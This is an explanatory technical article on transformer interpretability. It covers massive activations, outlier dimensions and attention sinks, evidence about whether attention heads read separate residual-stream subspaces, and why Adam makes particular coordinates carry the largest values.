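# Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks as obstacles to reading transformer subspaces independently

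## What does an attention head read, and what are outliers and sinks?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer to predict the next token. In trained transformers, a handful of these numbers are far larger than the rest, sometimes by a factor of ten thousand. Researchers study these large numbers under the names "outlier dimensions" and "massive activations". A few tokens, usually including the first one in the text, also receive most of the model's attention even when they carry little meaning. These tokens are called attention sinks.

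Extreme values matter for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Researchers commonly explain a head by identifying the small part of each token's numbers that it uses and leaving out the rest. This explanation, called a subspace account, is safe only if the omitted part doesn't affect what the head does, and very large numbers are the obvious ones to check for an effect.

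### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the description of a transformer that most interpretability work now uses. The model keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 coordinates (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024, *House of Cards*).

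The vector begins as an embedding, which the model looks up in a table with one entry per token type. Each layer then applies two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. If $x_i$ is the vector before block $i$ and $F_i$ is the computation in that block, then

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + F_i(x_i).$$

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it.

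Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel. Layers can pass different messages along it at the same time by storing them in different subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built from a few chosen directions. A tabletop, for example, is like a two-dimensional subspace of a room. The directions need not line up with the numbered coordinates. In Elhage and colleagues' account, the numbered coordinates have no special status, because you could rotate the stream and every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour. It is therefore puzzling that the extreme values fall on particular coordinates.

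### The matrices of one head

An attention block contains many heads that run in parallel, each with four learned matrices. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and a head has 128, the head's query matrix $W_Q$, key matrix $W_K$ and value matrix $W_V$ each map 4,096 numbers to 128, and its output matrix $W_O$ maps 128 numbers back to 4,096.

Suppose that a token with vector $x$ is receiving information, and that $y_t$ is the vector of the $t$-th token from which it may receive some. In a language model these are the token itself and all earlier ones. The head computes a query $q = W_Q x$ and a key $k_t = W_K y_t$, and multiplies them to get a score:

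$$w_t = q^\top k_t = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y_t = x^\top W_{QK}\, y_t.$$

A high score means the head takes a lot from token $t$. It takes the value vector $v_t = W_V y_t$, which $W_O$ maps back into the stream. If $a_t$ is the share of attention that token $t$ receives, the head adds $\sum_t a_t W_O W_V y_t$ to $x$. So $W_{QK}$ governs how much attention each token receives, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ governs what the head copies from it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

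Real models also divide the score by the square root of the head dimension, and Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Neither step lets the head read more of the stream.

The matrix $W_{QK}$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so on paper it could compare every direction of $x$ with every direction of $y_t$. It cannot do so in fact, because it is a product that passes through only 128 numbers. Its rank, the number of independent directions to which it responds, is at most 128. That leaves at least 3,968 independent directions in which $x$ can change without any effect on the query. If $u$ is a vector with $W_Q u = 0$, then

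$$W_Q(x + u) = W_Q x + W_Q u = W_Q x.$$

The same holds for keys and values. A head of this size reads about 3% of the stream's dimensions, and a subspace account starts from that fact. Elhage and colleagues add that heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces, in which case they don't interact.

The rank bound limits how many directions a head reads but does not determine which ones. A coordinate with a huge value may lie partly inside the 128-dimensional subspace a head reads and partly outside it.

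### Softmax, LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two steps are still missing from this description, and neither is linear.

To turn scores into shares of attention, the head applies the softmax function:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{w_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{w_{t'}}}.$$

The results are positive and add up to one. Because of the exponential, modest differences in score become large differences in attention. A token whose score is 5 points above another's receives about 148 times as much.

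The second step comes earlier. In the usual design, called Pre-Norm, the model normalises the residual vector before it applies $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Older models do this with LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of those coordinates, and then rescales each one:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_j, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \mu)^2.$$

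Here $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are a learned gain and bias for coordinate $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. Their replacement, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square alone:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = g_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}}.$$

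RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm in the original tests and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. The Llama models and many others now use it. Before applying its learned gains, RMSNorm keeps a vector's direction and sets its length to $\sqrt{d}$.

All three formulas divide by a number computed from a sum. In softmax, the sum runs over every token the head can look at. In LayerNorm and RMSNorm, it runs over every coordinate of one token's vector, including those a particular head doesn't read, and every head in the block shares the resulting normalisation factor for that token. RMSNorm squares the coordinates before adding them, so one coordinate with a value of 1,000 contributes as much to the sum as a million coordinates with a value of 1.

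Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis on the grounds that one can merge it into the neighbouring weight matrices "up to a variable scaling". This works for the gains and biases, which are the same for every input. The variable scaling is the normalisation factor, which differs from token to token.

### The assumption of independent reading

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, argue that this factor is too important to set aside. Their example is the induction circuit, a pair of heads in successive layers that continues a repeated phrase. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the circuit predicts "Potter".

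The circuit first needs a head that finds the token immediately before the current one and copies its identity forward. The head can find that token from its position alone. If the current token is number 57, the head attends to number 56, whatever word is there.

Menary and colleagues write the residual vector as a sum of parts that encode different things:

$$x = x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}} + x_{\text{prev-type}}.$$

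The parts hold the token's position, its type (which word it is) and the type of the token before it. If the parts lie in linearly independent subspaces, some matrix $P_{\text{pos}}$ extracts the position and discards the rest, so $P_{\text{pos}}\,x = x_{\text{pos}}$. A head whose query and key matrices incorporate this extraction gives scores that depend only on positions. Replacing "Potter" with any other single-token word leaves those scores unchanged.

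Independent reading means that what a head reads from a subspace stays the same when content outside that subspace changes. Menary and colleagues define a "semantic subspace" as an independent subspace that can fully determine where a head attends.

For a purely linear head, independent reading follows from the algebra. A Pre-Norm head, however, receives $x$ divided by a normalisation factor computed from the whole of $x$, so the word's identity can affect the size of the position signal. Softmax also creates dependence, because the attention that the previous token receives depends on the scores of all the other tokens, including any that score highly for reasons unrelated to position. In both cases, the size of the effect depends on how large the outside contributions are and how much they vary.

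### Three phenomena to keep apart

The residual stream at one layer is a table of numbers, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier dimension is a column whose values are unusually large in most rows. A massive activation is a single cell with an extreme value, and such cells appear only in a few fixed columns and in the rows of a few tokens.

Attention sinks appear in a table separate from this one, which belongs to a single head. Its rows are the tokens that receive information, its columns are the tokens that supply it, and each cell holds an attention weight. A sink is a token whose column has high weights in nearly every row, and this is true in many heads, whatever the token's content.

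Researchers came across outlier dimensions first. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, were studying how many weights one can delete before performance suffers in BERT, a family of text-encoding transformers that normalise at the end of each layer instead of the beginning. They looked for coordinates where the LayerNorm gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two, 308 and 381 out of 768. In a brief check on Wikipedia text, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at the coordinates this method selected. Zeroing both coordinates' gains and biases in all 12 layers, 48 parameters in total, raised the model's prediction loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of coordinates raised it to 2.31.

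In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to store the numbers in large models as 8-bit integers, which run from −127 to 127 in their simplest scheme. The largest value sets the scale for all the others. If it is 60, neighbouring integers stand for values about 0.47 apart, and anything smaller in magnitude than about 0.24 rounds to zero. They called a coordinate an "outlier feature" if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of sequence positions. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, they found no more than seven such coordinates. At about 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers spread to every layer and to 75% of sequence positions, and about 150,000 large values per sequence fell on only six coordinates.

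Xiao, Tian and colleagues named attention sinks a year later, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They were trying to run language models on very long texts by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, but the models broke down as soon as the first tokens dropped out. Llama-2-13B's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, compared with 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

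Xiao and colleagues then replaced those four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, so the original words had hardly mattered. Their attention plots of Llama-2-7B showed that heads in all but the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token. They attributed this to softmax, which makes the weights add up to one, so a head with no good match must still place its attention somewhere. The first token is convenient because all later tokens can attend to it. Massive activations explain much of how a token comes to attract so much attention inside the model.

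### The measurements of massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described and named the third phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count a value in the residual stream as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and about 1,000 or more times the median magnitude at that layer. They call this definition loose, but few values come near the boundary in the smaller models they examined. In Llama-2-13B, for example, the second-largest value is 781 and the third is 51.

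| Model | Largest magnitudes at one layer | Median | Coordinates | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264; 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

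A short sentence in Llama-2-7B produces about 40,000 numbers at a given layer, of which at most four are massive activations. These appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and remain almost constant until layer 30, near the top of the model. They also vary little between texts; over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs these values by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama-2-7B raised perplexity to infinity and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average left both almost unchanged. The model evidently needs the values to be present but gets almost no information about the particular text from them. Sun and colleagues therefore compare them to a bias term, a constant that a network adds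 regardless of its input.

The tokens that carry massive activations differ between models and don't always include the first token. Oh and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B, massive activations appeared on the first full stop instead of the first word. When they put the model's beginning-of-sequence token at the start, the massive activations moved from the full stop to that token.

### Overlap and inconsistent names

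The three phenomena are defined differently, but they can still occur in the same places. Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier dimensions and massive activations occur at the same coordinates. Using criteria based on those of Dettmers and colleagues, they found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

That separation does not hold in every model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model from Alibaba, the first token has values above 1,000 at coordinates 1806 and 1423. Coordinate 1423 is also consistently large for most other tokens, so it is both an outlier dimension and the location of a massive activation.

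Qiu and colleagues also give the clearest evidence that outlier dimensions are distinct from attention sinks and massive activations. They found outlier dimensions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, but no massive activations and no attention sinks on real tokens. These models have a learned term in the softmax denominator that takes up spare attention.

Papers use different names for the same thing. Kovaleva and colleagues write "outlier dimensions", Dettmers and colleagues write "outlier features", and Qiu and colleagues write "residual sinks". "Feature" is particularly confusing because Dettmers and colleagues use it for a numbered coordinate, while interpretability researchers such as Ferrando and colleagues use it for a property of the input that a person can understand.

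The word "sink" is also used in different senses. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, calls coordinates 1415 and 2533 of Llama-2 "sink dimensions". These are the coordinates of the model's massive activations, so they are not "residual sinks" in the sense of Qiu and colleagues. The paper's way of measuring the values is still useful. It divides the coordinate by the root mean square of the token's whole vector and flags the token if the result is 20 or more. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, a token that meets this threshold has at least about a tenth of its squared length in one coordinate.

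*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) uses "spike" for the tokens and coordinates that have massive activations, and keeps "sink" for the tokens and heads involved in attention sinks. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term "massive activations" but defines them as a small number of hidden channels (coordinates) with exceptionally large magnitudes, without mentioning tokens. Read literally, this definition would also cover an outlier dimension that is large for every token, which the 2024 definition was meant to exclude.

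## What is the evidence that heads read separate subspaces?

The size of a head's matrices limits it to a small subspace of the residual stream, but this doesn't show that the subspace contains anything a researcher could identify. A subspace account is useful only if particular directions carry particular signals and changing a signal changes what the head does. The best evidence comes from pairs of heads where an earlier head writes a signal that a later head reads.

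Here "separate" means that heads with different tasks mostly rely on different directions, a claim researchers can test. The residual stream is too small for every head to have directions of its own. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in most of this work, has a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 dimensions per head. The query subspaces of one layer's heads could just fit side by side (12 × 64 = 768), but those of all 144 heads could not.

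### How to measure communication between heads

An earlier head adds its output to the residual stream, and a later head may read that output through its query, key or value matrix. Elhage and colleagues call these three routes Q-, K- and V-composition.

Elhage and colleagues also introduced the composition score, which estimates from the weights alone how well one head's output lines up with another's input:

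$$C(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\,\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}.$$

$W_2$ is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$. $W_1$ is the later head's $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, its $W_{QK}^\top$ for Q-composition, and its $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 0 means that nothing the earlier head writes can reach the later head by that route.

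Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, rewrites the squared score as a weighted average:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

The weight $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength that lies in its $k$-th input direction, and $q_\ell$ is the corresponding share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction. The angle between the two directions is $\theta_{k\ell}$. Rotating one head's directions at random gives an average $C^2$ of exactly $1/d$, or 0.0013 for GPT-2 small.

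Under this formula, the score can miss a narrow signal. Suppose both heads spread their strength evenly over 64 directions and one pair of directions matches perfectly. That pair adds only $1/64^2$, or 0.00024, to $C^2$, less than a fifth of the chance level. If the calculation uses only the writer's matching direction, $C^2$ becomes $1/64$, about 12 times the chance level.

### Signals in one or two dimensions

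In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) ran into this problem while studying heads in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already shown to work together on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads then reduce a mover head's attention to "John", and the mover head copies "Mary" to the output.

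The composition scores of these pairs were no more reliably high than those of random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term, or component, reads one direction and writes one direction, with strength $s_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them.

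The noise largely disappeared. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a composition score with mover head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's components. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant component. Duplicate-token head 3.0 composed with the inhibition heads through two components. Merullo and colleagues also found an inhibition head with one dominant component in a second model, Pythia-160m.

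These are examples of Q-composition and V-composition. For K-composition, they tested the link between a previous-token head and an induction head and found no component that stood out. The induction circuit, which Menary and colleagues use to explain independent reading, depends on this link. The difference may be that an inhibition head only needs to indicate a position, while an induction head needs the identity of the previous token. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is hard to encode in one or two dimensions.

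### Interventions on the signals

A high composition score shows only that two heads could communicate. To test whether GPT-2 small uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues edited them and measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated name. Removing the best-matching component from one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, although removing it from head 7.3 alone had little effect. Keeping only the best-matching component in each inhibition head reduced the average difference from 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the strongest component in each head reduced it to 0.04, so a component's direction mattered more than its strength.

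They then replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with a point on the line that one of its components writes to. Moving the point one way along the line made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained no information about the sentence, so the line must encode position.

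Such interventions can mislead, because changing a subspace may affect the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues copied the signal between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the original name, compared with −8% for a published baseline. But the answer switched to the other name in only 35% of cases, so the channel is important but doesn't determine the answer alone.

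Merullo and colleagues used a harder task to show how much the subspace can hold. The model read a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one missing, and had to name the missing object. With three inhibition components, they could steer the mover head to individual positions in the list. The regions for different positions began to break up at about nine or ten objects. Setting the components to a suitable region raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. They chose the region using the position of the correct answer, so the result shows that the head can be controlled but is not a practical way to improve the model.

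### Which directions a head uses on a given input

Merullo and colleagues mostly chose components by examining weights. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, asked which ones contribute to a particular attention score. They applied the singular value decomposition to $W_{QK}$, after adding an extra row and column for the bias terms. The score between a receiving token $x$ and a source token $y$ is then a sum of 64 terms:

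$$w = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(x^\top u_k)(v_k^\top y).$$

A term is large only if $x$ has a large component along $u_k$ and $y$ has a large component along $v_k$. Franco and Crovella set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less, and treated the rest as the signal. On 256 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. Similarly few terms remained on 256 extracts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text.

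The small count is weaker evidence than it looks, because random terms could also produce it. If the 64 terms were random with a mean of zero, positive and negative terms would mostly cancel, and removing the largest three or four would typically bring a positive total down to zero. But random terms would not produce the same selection from one prompt to the next. Head 8.6 repeatedly used about six terms, and the previous-token head 4.11 used mainly one. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected for a head that has to compare whole words.

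Franco and Crovella used these terms to trace the signal from the mover heads back to the earlier heads that supplied it. The most frequent links involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known IOI heads that the method could have found. The same procedure on the full residual vectors missed most of the known heads.

They also removed individual signals or doubled them, which usually changed the edited vector's length by less than 1%. Removing a signal made the model worse at the task in almost every case they tested, and doubling it made the model better. The exceptions included some edits that reduced a head's attention to the token but improved the model's answer, probably because later heads compensated.

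### What the weights permit across a whole model

Both studies began with a circuit that researchers already understood. Wang instead calculated the composition score for every possible pair of heads in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, and extended the score to feed-forward neurons and embeddings. Depending on the model, 70% to 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. In randomly initialised models, only 2% to 3% were that far from chance on either side.

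Many pairs of heads overlap less than they would by chance, including 65% of pairs in GPT-2 small for V-composition and 34% for K-composition. In the Pythia models with public training checkpoints, strong overlap appeared within the first thousand training steps, and below-chance overlap developed later. Training therefore pushes some heads' outputs away from the directions that other heads read. It can also increase overlap, since 55% of GPT-2 small's pairs overlap more than chance for K-composition.

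The map recovered part of a known circuit without prior information about it. The previous-token head 4.11 ranked highest for K-composition with every induction head. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component for this kind of link. Together, these results suggest that the connection is real but spread over many directions.

Wang describes the map as a record of potential connections, not of the information that passes along them on a given input. To test one part of it, he grouped GPT-2 small's heads by their connections and froze the outputs of a 30-head group that contained all five induction heads. The model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy a repeated sequence of random tokens. Freezing random groups of the same size removed a median of 1.9%. The experiment confirms that the group matters for copying, but doesn't show which of its many possible connections the model used.

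Wang also looked for directions that many heads share, and deleted two of them from the stream at every layer. In six models this destroyed 82% to 96% of the copying ability. On ordinary text, the loss rose by 1.6 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms) in GPT-2 small and by 8.6 in Pythia-6.9B. A rise of 8.6 multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000, so the larger model had lost much more than copying. In GPT-2 small, the deleted directions were almost at right angles to the two largest outlier dimensions. In Pythia-6.9B, one direction in the deleted plane had a cosine of 0.84 with the plane of the outliers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of removing the shared directions from the effect of disturbing the outliers.

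### Do heads in the same layer read different things?

Composition scores compare what one head writes with what another reads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared the subspaces that different heads read. They used a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile. In the layer they studied, most heads gave at least some attention to the preceding token.

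For each of these heads, Bushnaq and colleagues identified the directions that $W_{OV}$ reads and gave more weight to those along which real activations vary. They then compared the overlap between heads with the overlap expected from random matrices with the same weighting. Most pairs were close to the random level or slightly below it, an effect they call very weak. Random subspaces in a wide stream overlap little, so the heads read largely different content, but there is little sign that training has pushed their subspaces further apart.

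In the query and key matrices, by contrast, a single pair of directions, one for queries and one for keys, drove attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query direction sharply reduced this attention in all the heads that had it. Heads can therefore share the directions that determine which tokens they attend to and still copy different information from those tokens.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) study ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their account, information passes between two tokens only if the tokens match a pair of singular directions in the query-key matrix and the source token also matches a direction that $W_{OV}$ reads. They report that words with more specific meanings, such as "Newton", lie further along the directions $W_{OV}$ reads than words such as "he".

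Another experiment measured how much one word changes the representation of a second word. It transferred the second word's whole hidden state into new prompts and measured the change in the model's answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, nouns for people and animals changed "who" more than "which". This shows that information flow in the model is selective, but it doesn't isolate a head or a subspace.

### How the studies treat normalisation and the first token

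The weight-based studies and the circuit studies differ in how they handle the normalisation factor and attention to the first token.

| Study | Models and inputs | Normalisation | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 small and some Pythia-160m; mainly IOI and object lists | No discussion of LayerNorm; scores use weights only, but interventions run the full model | No stated rule |
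| Franco and Crovella | GPT-2 small; IOI prompts and extracts from the Pile | Gains and biases folded into the weights; each token's actual factor applied | Attention to it excluded |
| Wang | Seven GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models; the map needs no input text | Gains and centring folded into the weights; the factor left out | No role in the map; copying tests begin with a beginning-of-sequence token |

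Franco and Crovella use the factor that each token had when the model ran. This is the right way to divide up an attention score after the fact, but it does not show what the head would have read if other content in the stream had been different, because the factor would have changed too. Their interventions barely test this because they hardly change the vector's length.

Wang points out that the missing factor multiplies everything a reader receives from a token by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking of the writers. This is correct for a single token, but an attention head compares keys from many tokens, and each token has its own factor.

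Franco and Crovella exclude the first token because it often acts as an attention sink, and they analyze only cases where a head gives more than half of its attention to one other token. The attention difference that Merullo and colleagues use can hide the first token's share. A difference of 0.4 could come from 0.7 on one name and 0.3 on the other, or from 0.4 on one name, none on the other and 0.6 on the first token. A subspace account based on these measurements can be accurate for the positions where a head is active and still leave out what determines whether it is active.

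## Why do the largest values fall on single coordinates?

The largest values fall on particular numbered coordinates, such as 1415 and 2533 in Llama-2-7B, although nothing in the architecture obviously requires this. The main suspected cause is Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models, because it scales each weight's update separately. Experiments since 2023 have strengthened the evidence for this explanation, but they also show that other factors contribute.

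### Which changes of coordinates leave a model the same

Suppose a matrix $R$ multiplies every vector in the residual stream. To compensate, you multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and undo $R$ in every matrix that reads from it:

$$x \to Rx, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to R\,W_{\text{out}}, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}.$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ stands for any reading matrix, such as a head's $W_Q$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ for any writing matrix, including the embedding table. Each block then computes $W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}Rx = W_{\text{in}}x$, the same as before, so the model makes the same predictions.

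In a model without normalisation, $R$ can be any invertible matrix, even one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. RMSNorm divides each vector by a multiple of its length, so $R$ must also preserve every vector's length. This makes $R$ orthogonal ($R^\top R = I$), which means it can only rotate or reflect. (Multiplying the whole stream by one constant is also harmless, because RMSNorm removes the constant.) *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves that any orthogonal $R$ leaves the output of an RMSNorm transformer unchanged. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) makes the same distinction between general invertible matrices and orthogonal ones.

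A rotation would also mix coordinates with different learned gains, but any rotation is possible once you merge the gains into the next reading matrix by replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}\,\text{diag}(g)$.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the all-ones direction special. With the subtraction, $R$ must be orthogonal and also map that direction to itself or its opposite. Ashkboos and colleagues remove the second requirement by subtracting the mean earlier, in the embedding table and in every writing matrix, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. Either way, the all-ones direction weights every coordinate equally, so it doesn't explain why a large value would fall on just one.

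If training also had no preferred directions, a large feature would point in a random direction. Each of its $d$ coordinates would then have a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the feature's length, or 1/64 of it in Llama-2-7B, where $d = 4{,}096$. A feature of length 2,622, the size of the model's largest massive activation, would have a magnitude of about 41 on a typical coordinate and perhaps 150 on the largest.

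Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) used this argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* to conclude that something in the model or its training must break the symmetry. They say the residual stream has a privileged basis, meaning that its coordinate directions behave differently from random ones.

### The kurtosis test

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They counted a coordinate as an outlier at a given layer if its magnitude exceeded 6 anywhere in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates. This rule is looser than the one Dettmers and colleagues used, since one value above the threshold among 131,072 tokens is enough for a coordinate to count, so the total may include coordinates that are large on only a few tokens.

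They also wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and chose kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector with mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

The neutral kurtosis is 3, because a normal distribution has that kurtosis whatever its scale. A standard way to pick a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and then rescale the vector. If each feature has a random direction, its coordinates therefore look like normal samples, and so do the coordinates of a sum of many such features.

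The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to single large values. In a vector of 1,280 coordinates, 1,279 of them standard normal and one equal to 20, the kurtosis is about 74. As the large value grows, the kurtosis approaches the number of coordinates. A kurtosis well above 3 reveals a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features whose coordinates happened to be normally distributed would also give 3.

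The kurtosis in the 200-million-parameter model, averaged over many tokens, was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations. First tokens alone are unlikely to explain the high average. Only one token in every 1,024 is a first token, and a token's kurtosis can be at most about 1,280, so first tokens could add only about 1.25 to the average. The test therefore mostly measures outlier dimensions and provides little evidence about massive activations.

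### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

The tails of the activations stayed as heavy or became slightly heavier when Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector and no mean subtraction. The new model performed as well as the original. LayerNorm had seemed the most likely cause because it was the only step in the original model's computation that treated coordinates individually.

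Rounding was another proposed cause. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and lose small values when they add them to large ones, so a model might benefit from keeping features of different sizes on different coordinates. One test was to multiply all the trained RMSNorm model's matrices by a random rotation $R$ or its transpose. The test loss, about 3.02 nats, rose by less than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

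Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with rotations built in. The first applied a single random rotation to everything a layer wrote to the residual stream, and the inverse rotation to everything a layer read. With exact arithmetic, this would not affect how the weights develop, because it changes only the coordinates in which the model holds the stream between layers. The second model used a different random rotation for every read and every write, so no two layers worked in the same coordinates.

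Both models trained as well as the baseline, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream. Inside the layers, the shared-rotation model had tails as heavy as the baseline's once the inverse rotation had returned the vectors to the layers' own coordinates. Its outliers had followed the coordinates of the weights, so they are unlikely to come from how the computer stores the stream. In the model with independent rotations, the tails inside the layers were slight and mostly confined to early layers, which suggests that a large outlier needs many layers to add to the same coordinate.

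Adam was the strongest remaining influence that depends on the coordinates of the weights. Elhage and colleagues called it the likely but unproven cause. They had not trained a model with a different optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), and they allowed that another, unidentified mechanism might be involved.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest optimiser. It moves the weights against the gradient $g$, the vector that shows how the loss changes with each weight. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight $\theta_i$, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

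$$m_i \leftarrow \beta_1 m_i + (1-\beta_1)\,g_i, \qquad v_i \leftarrow \beta_2 v_i + (1-\beta_2)\,g_i^2, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old values decay in the averages, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A weight with consistently small gradients gets about the same step size as one with large gradients.

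Two weights are enough to show the effect of a rotation. Suppose their gradient is $(3, 1)$. SGD takes the step $-\eta(3, 1)$. On Adam's first step, after the usual correction for averages that start at zero, $m_i$ equals $g_i$ and $\sqrt{v_i}$ equals $|g_i|$. Their ratio is the sign of $g_i$, so Adam takes the step $-\eta(1, 1)$.

In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same problem has gradient $(1.41, 2.83)$. SGD's step is $-\eta(1.41, 2.83)$, which is still $-\eta(3, 1)$ in the old axes. Adam's step is $-\eta(1, 1)$ in the new axes, because both gradient components are still positive. In the old axes that is $-\eta(1.41, 0)$, so the second weight doesn't move. SGD is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the problem only rotates its path, but Adam is not.

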